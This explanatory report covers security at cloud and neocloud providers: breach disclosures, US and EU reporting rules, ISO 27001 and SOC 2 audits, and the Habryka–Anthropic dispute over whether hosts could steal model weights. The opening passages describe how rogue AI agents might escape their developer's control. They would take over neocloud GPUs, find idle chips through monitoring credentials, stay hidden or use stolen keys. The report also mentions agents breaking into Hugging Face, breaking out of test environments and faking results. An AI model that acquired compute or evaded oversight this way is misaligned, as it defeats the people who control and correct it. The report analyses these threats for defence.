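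Stealing the weights would be easier if the agents' developer ran its model at the neocloud, since the weights and the chips would be in the same place. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rent GPUs from neoclouds.

### Access, idle chips and staying hidden

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates neoclouds, describe the firm's tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. At one provider, they found software more than two years out of date and poor separation between customers. In an afternoon, they built an attack that ran code in another customer's environment, using a second account of their own as the victim. At several others, they could still escape a container through Nvidia's 2025 container flaw, a year after Nvidia had fixed it, though they did not try to escape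 the surrounding virtual machine. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider opened every server.

The testers found these problems mostly by checking for known flaws and wrong settings. They also started as customers, which an agent with a stolen payment card could do too. SemiAnalysis doesn't name the providers that did worst, and says they have since fixed the problems. None of its tests took over a whole neocloud. An intruder would need access to the control plane or an operator's credentials to do that.

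Spare chips may be easier to find. At one provider, a monitoring dashboard used a credential that could read measurements from every customer's machines, much like the monitoring system through which intruders entered Rackspace Spot. The measurements showed that many GPUs were idle. An intruder could have used this information to pick GPUs that could be used that night without anyone noticing. But neoclouds lose money on idle chips and try to rent them out, so the agents might have to keep moving to other chips.

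Staying unnoticed would probably be harder. A large model in constant use draws a lot of power, and a customer who has paid for a server will complain if it is slow. The intruder in Sakura Internet's sales system went unnoticed for years but needed very little computing power. The agents at Hugging Face lasted about two days. But agents with a thousand servers might do a good deal of damage in two days, especially if they broke into another provider.

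AI agents could also get more computing power as LLMjackers do, by using stolen keys, without taking over any servers. But the models would still run on an AI company's or cloud provider's servers, and the company could cancel the key, which is a drawback for an agent trying to escape its developer's control. Taking over a neocloud would be much more difficult, but harder to undo from outside.

### What neoclouds say, and what has happened

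CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole cloud, including login controls, container security, encryption and network controls. Nebius has added stronger controls and brought in CrowdStrike to protect its infrastructure. These measures cover the right areas, but listing them doesn't show how well they work. According to Nanos and colleagues, Together is the only neocloud known to pay outsiders who report flaws, as some hyperscalers do. The hyperscalers have gaps too. Azure clusters that SemiAnalysis tested were using an outdated Nvidia driver.

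No public report describes AI agents taking over a neocloud. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists many breaches from the weeks before 30 November, including those at Fireworks AI and Cloud One, but no such takeover. Other misbehaviour by agents is fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

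Investigators might not recognise a small takeover as one. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had attacked it, but it could not tell whether anyone was directing them. If OpenAI's alerts had not gone off, investigators might still think the attacker was a criminal.

### Criminals who use AI

A criminal who uses AI agents chooses the target and collects the proceeds. Police can look for that person, and the victim can often guess the motive. When agents act on their own, their developer has to find out what went wrong in training or testing, and may be able to stop the attack by shutting the agents down.

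News reports often blur the distinction. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. Despite the headline, someone presumably set it up to collect the coins. This is closer to Paige Thompson's mining on stolen AWS accounts than to Sutskever's scenario. The same is true of the AI-assisted attack on Railway, where the attackers wanted keys they could sell.

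On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access, so thefts of AI keys may be enabling further break-ins. The centre judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes much the same view of the Hugging Face intrusion.

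Faster attacks give defenders less time to respond, even when the methods are old. Chainstack's attacker took three days to get from a test system to production, time a security team could have used to find them. An attack that takes 13 hours and begins on a Saturday may be over before anyone comes to work. Because attacks now take less work, it is also worth attacking small platforms such as Zeabur, which few skilled criminals would once have spent a week on.

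So far the evidence for a wider change is mixed. In August, Nanos and colleagues looked for AI's effect on the number of newly published software flaws and found none in most of the statistics they checked. But those figures count reported flaws and are little guide to how quickly attackers use them. Saxe thinks defenders have benefited more from AI than attackers until now, because they can use it to fix many bugs and watch their networks. OpenAI expects criminals to soon copy and improve on the methods its agents used at Hugging Face.

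## What customers are told, and what certificates prove

Hugging Face announced the AI agents' break-in the same week it detected them. Sakura Internet's customers waited much longer, because the company didn't discover the intrusion into its sales system until more than three years after it began. A customer can't inspect its provider's control plane or most of its internal logs, so it usually depends on the provider to notice and report a break-in. Otherwise, the first sign may be a call from a security firm, a news story or an unexplained bill.

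### Who noticed, and when customers heard

| Break-in | First to notice | Time from entry to detection | When customers heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A customer (the State Department) | About a month | Commerce Department after 8 days, the public after 26 |
| Sakura Internet's sales system | Sakura | More than three years | 10 days after the anomaly that led to the discovery |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | About two days | The same week |
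| Railway | Railway | Six and a half hours | Two days later |
| Fireworks AI, second breach | Fireworks | Less than a day | Notion got a first alert after 9 days and confirmation after 15 |
| Northflank | Wiz, though some customers had already seen misuse of their keys | Not public | Within days |
| Rackspace Spot | A customer | About a day | Within about two days |

The quickest detections mostly involved intruders who did a lot in a short time. Railway's attacker tried many routes at once, and the agents at Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Storm-0558 and the intruder at Sakura only read data, using access that looked normal. The short times in the table are therefore weak evidence of how soon the same companies would notice an intruder who quietly read data over a long period.

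According to Inc. Russia, Railway first warned its customers on 22 October, a day after it had removed the attacker. Cursor told users about the altered Claude Code extension on 30 October, and Inc. Russia reports that it blocked the last of the intruder's activity two days later, on 1 November. An early announcement can also alert the intruder, but people who had installed the extension needed to know immediately.

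It is sometimes unclear when a provider could have known about a breach. Nine days before Vercel disclosed its April breach, one of its customers apparently learned that credentials had leaked, according to Trend Micro, a security company. The alert went to the customer, so it doesn't prove that Vercel knew by then. Vercel (2026) kept updating its bulletin as the investigation went on, and closed the incident on 16 October, six months later.

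Each extra company in a chain adds to the delay. Notion could not warn its own customers until Fireworks had worked out whose data the intruder had reached. Infobae reports that Notion then let owners of affected workspaces open a security page and share a link that each member could use to download their own stolen transcripts. This was unusually helpful because members could search the text for passwords instead of guessing what they might have typed months before.

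### Why the first notice is often incomplete

Providers often know very little when they first have to decide what to tell customers. Railway told all its customers to replace their keys before it had published a cause or said how many were affected, as UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports. It later estimated that the breach affected at most 1.85% of workspaces. Fireworks, by contrast, first described a limited intrusion, then a month later added billing details, datasets and incomplete models to the list of what was affected. Changing a key unnecessarily, as most of Railway's customers did, is much less harmful than leaving a stolen key in use for a month.

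Some companies delay disclosure until they are more certain. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft put off contacting the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2023 because it did not yet know the root cause. CISA was meanwhile trying to reproduce the intruders' method in a test account. When CISA contacted Microsoft about the test, Microsoft confirmed that it had already seen it.

Privacy law and contracts can also delay the sharing of information about a breach. Storm-0558 had entered some government employees' personal accounts, but Microsoft could not at first give the employees' names to the government and suggested that it get a warrant. These restrictions help prevent providers from handing over customers' details too freely. They do not explain why Microsoft named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public post without warning the department.

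A provider may not have the records to give a full answer, which is why Sakura could not explain some of the activity on its rental servers. In other cases the records exist, but customers can't see them. The Commerce Department asked for logs that Microsoft's investigators had used, but received only some of them, along with a list of network addresses to search for. The Board found that this kept the department from fully assessing its losses.

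Customers hear even less about flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The software industry numbers publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that administrators know which updates to install. Customers don't have to install anything to fix a flaw in a provider's own cloud, and the provider usually has no duty to list it. Microsoft did list the Entra ID flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported, seven weeks after fixing it. Customers who never hear of a flaw can't check their logs for signs that someone used it, or judge how often their provider makes such mistakes. However, listing every flaw could bury the entries that require action under thousands that don't.

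### Oracle's denial and the OVHcloud claim

In March 2025 someone on a hacking forum offered to sell about six million records, supposedly from the login servers of Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that Oracle Cloud had been breached. As evidence accumulated, SecurityWeek reports, Oracle began telling customers privately, reportedly by word of mouth, that someone had got into some of its systems. It sent written notices on 7 April, more than two weeks after the news broke. In them, Oracle said that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current service, had "NOT experienced a security breach", and that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI.

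Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* calls Oracle's denial technically true, because the breached servers belonged to an older service, Oracle Cloud Classic. Kevin Beaumont, who had also examined Rackspace's email servers, called it wordplay. Paganini of the website Security Affairs quotes him as saying that Oracle had renamed its older cloud services "Classic" but still managed them, so a denial about "Oracle Cloud" didn't cover them. Beaumont also accused Oracle of getting a page removed from the Internet Archive that showed the attacker had been able to write to one of Oracle's web servers.

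The two sides also disagree about how old the data was. Oracle told some clients that nobody had used the system since 2017, but Computing found that the leaked records included some from late 2024 and 2025. heise online's *Oracle intrusion* describes samples obtained directly from the attacker, which contain email addresses, several kinds of password hash, Oracle's internal tenant identifiers, and timestamps as late as March 2025. Software can update records on a server that no customer uses, so the timestamps don't prove that customers were still using the system, but they make it hard to believe that the servers held only abandoned data from 2017.

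Oracle said the hacker had obtained no usable passwords because the passwords were encrypted or hashed. Hashing protects a long, random password well, but a thief can run common passwords through the same calculation until one matches. Oracle told customers in the notice that OCI was safe, but they also needed to know whether their own accounts were on the two servers and whether any of those passwords were still in use elsewhere.

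A provider's denial may also be correct. On 24 March 2026, a new user of a hacking forum claimed to have broken into OVHcloud, a large French provider, through an administrator's account. *Alleged OVHcloud Data Breach Exposes Millions of Customers and Server Infrastructure* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have data on about 1.6 million business customers and 5.9 million active websites. The seller's proof was a single line of data, which OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, said was not in the company's databases. The claim remains unconfirmed and may well be false. Security analysts gave it a high severity score, but the score reflected how much data the seller claimed to have and was not evidence that the theft had happened.

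Notion faced a similar offer in June 2026. Pyykonen (2026) says in *Security update (July ‘26)* that the company investigated with an outside partner and found that the seller had fabricated the material. Companies deny true and false claims in much the same words, so customers have to look at the evidence. Oracle's attacker released data that journalists could examine, while OVHcloud's seller offered almost nothing to check.

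### The Board's advice and what followed it

The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted every provider to include security logs in the basic price. It proposed that a group led by CISA agree on a minimum standard. Under this standard, providers would log all access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, let the customer see the logs, and keep them for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the victims of Storm-0558 to trace what it had read, but much too short for an intrusion like the one in Sakura's sales system.

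The Board advised providers to disclose what they know, say what they don't know, and correct significant errors promptly. It also advised them to list all their security flaws in the CVE catalogue, including those that customers can't fix, and to report suspected attacks by states to the US government even when no law requires it.

Several victims had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam, so the Board proposed an alert that a phone's operating system would show, similar to the "amber alerts" that American phones display when a child is missing. Providers would also confirm that high-risk victims had received their warnings. Such an alert would be hard to ignore at first, but people would probably start dismissing it if providers used it for minor incidents.

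All of this was advice. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025). In a letter published that May, four senators asked the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Its future was still undecided in September 2025, when Greene argued for keeping and improving it in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). He compared the Board to the agency that investigates American plane crashes.

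No public body has taken over that job. In July 2026 ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) described ANCHOR-CI, a new CISA alliance through which government and industry share information. In late November the White House said it would reorganise its cybersecurity work through two security councils and that CISA planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). None of these changes creates a panel to investigate a provider's breach and publish what went wrong, though they may well help the government respond to attacks. The public still gets independent findings when a company allows them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but the company then has some control over what the investigators can see and publish.

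### Reporting duties in the United States and the EU

No US law in force in early December 2026 requires every compute provider to report a serious break-in. Publicly traded companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. Defence contractors with security clearance must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains. State laws require notice to people whose personal information was stolen, which is how the number of Uber drivers affected by the Fireworks breach became known. A private hosting company that loses only its customers' API keys may not have to report the theft under any of these rules.

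A broader reporting duty is close. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it doesn't bind companies until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

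Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Most small businesses would be exempt. The reports would go to CISA, which could use them to warn other targets, but a provider's customers would not automatically receive them.

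The EU's NIS2 directive goes further. Member states apply it through their own laws, and it covers cloud and data centre providers of medium size or larger. A company with seven employees, like Zeabur, would normally be too small. Covered providers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to harm.

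The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a provider that stores personal data for another company to tell that company of a breach "without undue delay", but sets no number of hours. The customer then has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the customer's deadline to 96 hours and requiring it to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches.

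Laws written for personal data and disrupted services are poorly suited to the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy weights without exposing personal data or interrupting a service. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by asking developers of the most capable models to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. But signing the code is voluntary, and developers can report only what they notice themselves or learn from their provider.

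### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits test

Since customers can't inspect a provider, many ask for a certificate. Fireworks AI lists an ISO 27001 certificate, two related ones for privacy and AI management, and a SOC 2 Type II report. According to Fireworks, the ISO 27001 certificate verifies that it has a documented security programme with controls over access, encryption, incident response and suppliers. Intruders got into Fireworks in October 2026, first with an employee's credentials and then through a supplier, so both attacks came through areas the certificate covers.

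ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. An auditor checks that a company has identified its risks, decided how to deal with each, made someone responsible for it and kept reviewing the results. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. It can also leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it explains why.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm looks more closely at what staff actually do. The company describes its system and lists its controls, such as removing employees' access within a day of their leaving. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For Type II, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, often by examining a sample of cases.

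An auditor who checks a sample is likely to catch a control that fails often but can easily miss rare exceptions. Suppose a company forgets to remove access for 1% of departing employees, and the auditor examines 25 departures. The chance that the auditor finds no failures is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A single account can be enough for an attacker, as when Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test account.

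Neither audit includes an attempt to break in. Companies can pay for that separately, and Fireworks says it has regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack its systems. The standards leave most technical choices to the company, so an auditor could approve a system in which one signing key covers every customer. The Board found a similar weakness in the US government's rules for cloud providers, which did not consistently require sound practices. The Board wanted officials to be able to order a special review of an approved cloud service after an especially serious incident.

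If a company rents machines from another provider, its SOC 2 report may exclude that provider's controls, as long as it says so. A badge on the company's website doesn't show which machines the auditor examined or which controls failed. To learn that, a customer has to read the full report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

Audits are still useful. One audit can serve thousands of customers who can't each send inspectors to the same provider, and a provider that can't pass probably has worse problems than one that can. Preparing for an audit also makes a company list its systems, name someone to handle incidents and regularly review who has access to what. Such a review might have found the old administrators' tokens at Zeabur.

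A breach at a certified company doesn't show that certificates are useless, either. Measuring how much they help would require comparing certified and uncertified providers that are similar in size and equally attractive to thieves. Fireworks' large customer base made it a tempting target with or without certificates, and the company detected both intrusions itself.

Governments have also found it hard to impose outside assessments. The Pentagon had planned to require them for many defence contractors from 10 November 2026, but it suspended the requirement and began reviewing the whole programme, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

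### Which break-ins become public

The public record contains a lot about companies that explain their failures. Railway published a to-the-minute timeline of its attacker's moves, including those that followed Railway's own incomplete repair, so outsiders can study its mistakes in detail. Fireworks' cloud provider had a security incident in the same week, but the public knows of it only from Fireworks. Qubole's breach also became known through other companies. Counting published incidents would make Railway look less safe than companies that say nothing. Small platforms that host other developers' code may also be overrepresented in such a count, because their customers expect a technical explanation and can easily move elsewhere.

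Crimes committed for money are also easier to detect than espionage. Ransomware stops servers and stolen AI keys run up bills, but a spy can copy files without doing either, so the victim may never look for a theft. Few organisations have the logs and staff that the State Department used to detect Storm-0558, so the victims in known espionage cases are disproportionately governments and the largest companies. The lack of reported espionage at neoclouds could mean that spies haven't targeted them, or that nobody there has noticed.

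Disclosure laws add to the imbalance because they mostly cover personal data. Uber had to tell state officials how many drivers' licences an intruder took, and those figures are public. No comparable filing lists the incomplete models that Fireworks said an intruder had reached, or their owners.

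## Can AI developers rely on providers to protect model weights?

The incomplete models that an intruder reached at Fireworks AI were probably customised versions of public ones. The most valuable models belong to a few large developers, but many of these models also run on rented machines. Anthropic is one of these developers, and in November 2025 people argued publicly over whether the companies that host its model Claude could steal it. Much of the argument was about the wording of Anthropic's policy, but every developer that sends its weights to someone else's data centre faces the risk that the host could steal them.

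### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic is probably not meeting the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. His first premise is that a model's weights are at most as safe as the machines that hold them. If a provider's staff can copy the weights, Anthropic's precautions in its own offices won't stop them.

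The second premise is that Anthropic had promised to stop them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force set a security standard, ASL-3, meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed criminals, terrorist groups and "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it covered. Habryka took the last group to include any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all host Claude.

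Third, Habryka inferred that the weights were in ordinary data centres, because the three companies offered Claude in so many regions. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the provider couldn't alter. A senior executive at a provider could therefore order a theft, and staff could carry it out by changing a few log entries or by placing one of Anthropic's new servers on a machine they chose.

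Habryka's last premise was that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract weights without much difficulty, since weights are readable in memory while a model runs. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which lists protections that most data centres lacked. He concluded that Anthropic had probably broken its promise.

The policy made exceptions for states that specifically target Anthropic and for about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that the hyperscalers fit neither exception. A thief who can open the server doesn't need an unknown flaw, and if the list of groups included Amazon and Google, it would be hard to keep it to ten.

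The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of them are guesses about private arrangements. Anthropic may have negotiated protections that ordinary customers don't get. Habryka was also much less sure that anyone would attempt such a theft than that it could succeed. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which shows that large companies sometimes take such risks.

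On Twitter he gave a rough calculation of when a theft might be worth the risk. Suppose that 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best AI model, that a theft would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and that the company has a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value, so the theft is worth it only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value. This leaves out the executives who would have to order the theft, who could go to prison for it and have much less to gain than the company does. That is a good reason to think the 6% is, if anything, too high.

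### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment in which it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka answered that if this meant a provider couldn't extract the weights even on an executive's orders, Anthropic was keeping its promise, but he remained sceptical because he had only Clinton's word.

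Habryka says Clinton later told him briefly that a change made on 14 May 2025 dealt with the problem. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It widened the group that ASL-3 did not have to stop from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made the change eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3.

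Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also relied on the footnote. He said the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope, and doubted that the hyperscalers had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Clinton's first reply would reassure someone worried about theft by a provider only if the protections work against the provider itself, and a developer can protect its weights equally well everywhere without being able to stop the provider. Karnofsky in effect conceded that the policy may not require protections that can.

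Karnofsky's reason for drawing the line there was that, at the time, he was mainly worried about individuals or small terrorist groups using a model to cause mass harm. Security that stops most opportunistic thieves provides much of the protection needed against them, and Microsoft is unlikely to pass Claude's weights to terrorists. Habryka accepted that this was a reasonable priority, but complained that the policy didn't make this clear and that readers had taken the mention of corporate espionage at face value.

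One participant in the discussion questioned whether better security was desirable at all. If rivals can steal a model that cost $100 billion to train, companies may hesitate to race to build one, and a government could examine a stolen copy to see whether the model was dangerous. But anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so theft would be a very risky way to slow the race.

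### Who counts as an insider

Under the policy, an insider counted as sophisticated if they had standing access to the systems that run the weights or could ask for temporary access. But the policy didn't define "insider". Habryka read the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought it also covered people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a CISA page that seemed to support him.

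The rest of the document supports Habryka's reading. Its list of attackers names "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and it covers third-party hosts in a separate requirement. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some security background, and found nobody outside Anthropic who thought the wider meaning was natural. Another participant searched a well-known report on weight security by the research institute RAND and found that its examples of insider threats were almost always employees, though it introduced them with "e.g.", which allows for other kinds of insider.

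Habryka estimated that the wider definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and other readers had expected 50 to 100. The number matters because an outside attacker can bribe, threaten or hack any of them. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who had it.

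Habryka objected that almost nobody at a provider would have *authorised* access to the weights. The policy's exception depended on access to the systems that process the weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

This concession narrows the exception but makes the promise harder to keep. If the exception covers everyone who can reach the machines, Anthropic has promised no protection against thousands of people, some of whom work for its competitors. If it covers only people with permission to access the weights, then ASL-3 is supposed to stop a data centre technician who lacks that permission. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details and it wasn't his decision, while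 Habryka thought Anthropic probably wasn't.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about what the exception would permit. Habryka said that on the wider reading, Anthropic could hand its weights to the head of a rival company without breaching the policy. Karnofsky answered that an attacker outside the standard's scope can still cause what Anthropic would treat as a security incident. That is a fair point about Anthropic's intentions, but customers and regulators who read the policy want to know which thefts the company has committed to preventing.

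Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would accept his reading, which seems about right given the wording. Whether Anthropic was in breach also depends on what a technician at Amazon, Google or Microsoft can do with one of its servers, and nobody has published enough to settle that.

### What Anthropic says now

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the matter. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy now centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own plans and regular risk reports.

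The first of these reports, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), repeats most of the disputed wording. It says the company's security programme protects weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors", but excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines almost exactly as before. It still doesn't say whether an insider can work for another company. It explains the exclusion more openly than the old policy did, saying that defending against such insiders, or against the most capable states, would take more investment in security than Anthropic had made so far.

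The report also lists ten of the controls that protect the weights. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, only approved Anthropic devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and the company's systems reject stolen credentials used from an unapproved network. These controls would have helped against many of the intrusions at cloud customers, including those at Snowflake's clients and at the European Commission. But most of them control who can log in, which doesn't stop a provider's technician from reading a server's memory, because the technician doesn't have to log in to any of Anthropic's systems.

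The rewritten policy is stricter about insiders in its advice to others. It recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including a company's chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also describes the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. If he is right, a dispute like Habryka's would be less likely today, but only because Anthropic has promised less.

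Anthropic has since raised its standards. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect weights better. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (2026), the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to make theft by hackers harder, but they may offer less protection against a provider if they are in its buildings.

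### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each matched to attackers of a given strength. A developer reaches a level if its security would probably stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
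| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million and about a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and several years |

RAND judged that level 5 was impossible to reach at the time and that developers would need help from national security agencies to get there. Anthropic's ASL-3 is roughly comparable to level 3, except that it doesn't cover threats from the insiders with the most access.

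The scale works better for outside attackers than for attackers inside a provider. It ranks attackers mainly by skill, money and time, but a provider's staff already have physical access to the machines. A technician with a few thousand dollars of equipment might manage a theft that would cost an outside group millions. A developer that claims level 3 or 4 should therefore say whether the claim still holds when the attacker works for its provider.

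Other companies have adapted the scale. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has four levels, the highest of which is meant to resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal model weights. Google DeepMind uses levels in line with RAND's. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI companies' policies, DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and level 3 for those that substantially speed up AI research. It recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate that research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

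### What other developers and regulators require of hosts

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover the security of model weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually explicit about outside hosts, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This supports Clinton's statement that the cloud had no exemption, and makes it harder to argue that the commitment never covered a partner's staff.

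For models with high-risk capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires threat modelling, several layers of defence, access management, secure development and supply chains, operational security and audits. Cloud providers are part of OpenAI's supply chain, so the framework presumably covers them. But OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these measures have to stop, so nobody could make Habryka's argument against the framework. Anthropic got into this dispute partly because its policy was specific, and a vague policy is easier to comply with.

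Google DeepMind depends less on outside providers because its parent company owns data centres, though Google also rents some chips from neoclouds. Amazon and Microsoft also host their own models. According to METR, Microsoft says in its framework that it encrypts the weights of its high-risk models and protects them against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Amazon says that its models run on its Nitro system and that staff need hardware security tokens to work with them. These statements describe how the two companies protect their own models, so a tenant whose model runs in the same data centre can't assume that it gets all the same protection unless its contract says so.

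xAI says its security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state thief. Meta promises to guard its riskiest models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which would allow it to accept a weakness that was expensive to remove.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable models also leaves much to the developer. According to the commitment quoted by METR, companies that sign agree to adequately protect their models and "their physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle", so that the risk from theft is acceptable. It is unclear from the wording whether a rented server counts as the developer's infrastructure. But the commitment covers a model's whole life, and a model may spend much of that on rented machines, so a developer would struggle to argue that its duty ends when it uploads the weights.

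California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers a provider's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the requirement is only to describe the security arrangements, so a developer could meet it by honestly describing weak ones.

### The case for trusting a hyperscaler

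A developer that distrusts its providers could build its own data centres, but it would then need its own guards, vetted technicians, trustworthy hardware and people to watch for intruders at night. The hyperscalers already have these and spread the cost over many customers. Amazon's framework, as quoted by METR, says that Amazon's systems detect and stop millions of threats a day and that the company shares information about them with governments and other providers.

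Independent tests support part of this case. When researchers attacked AWS through a flaw in its processors, they got none of its customers' data. AWS also runs separate clouds for classified US government work, and Anthropic uses them to serve a version of Claude to officials with security clearances. Several people who disagreed with Habryka argued that a provider can use cameras, staff vetting and access records to make theft by insiders difficult, even if the chips themselves offer no protection. Habryka replied that most of Claude's weights are in ordinary data centres, not classified ones.

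AI developers' own security records aren't reassuring either. Mathur reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its test agents had taken over one of its internal systems. Smaller hosting providers, such as Zeabur and CloudNordic, have often done worse.

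Most developers are therefore probably safer from outside criminals with a hyperscaler than on their own, but the case for using one is weaker against states. Storm-0558 obtained a key to almost every mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email. Its success suggests that a large provider needs much better defences than a small company just to offset its greater appeal to spies. In a postscript, Habryka worried that adding Microsoft as a host might let many more attackers reach Claude's weights, though he said he was not at all confident of this.

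The case doesn't address theft by the provider itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with their customers'. The main restraints on them are the law, their reputation and the business they would lose if customers found out. Those are strong restraints on a company, but weaker ones on an employee who needs money or is secretly working for someone else. The case also doesn't show that neoclouds are as safe as hyperscalers, and SemiAnalysis found serious weaknesses at some neoclouds.

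### One model at four providers

Developers often use several providers at once, to reach more customers or because no single provider has enough chips. Anthropic's February report lists four ways to use its main models: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. An extra provider helps if another has an outage, but it also gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights.

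Suppose that a model is at four providers and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing it to a thief. If the four risks are independent, the formula for break-ins among several suppliers applies here too, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

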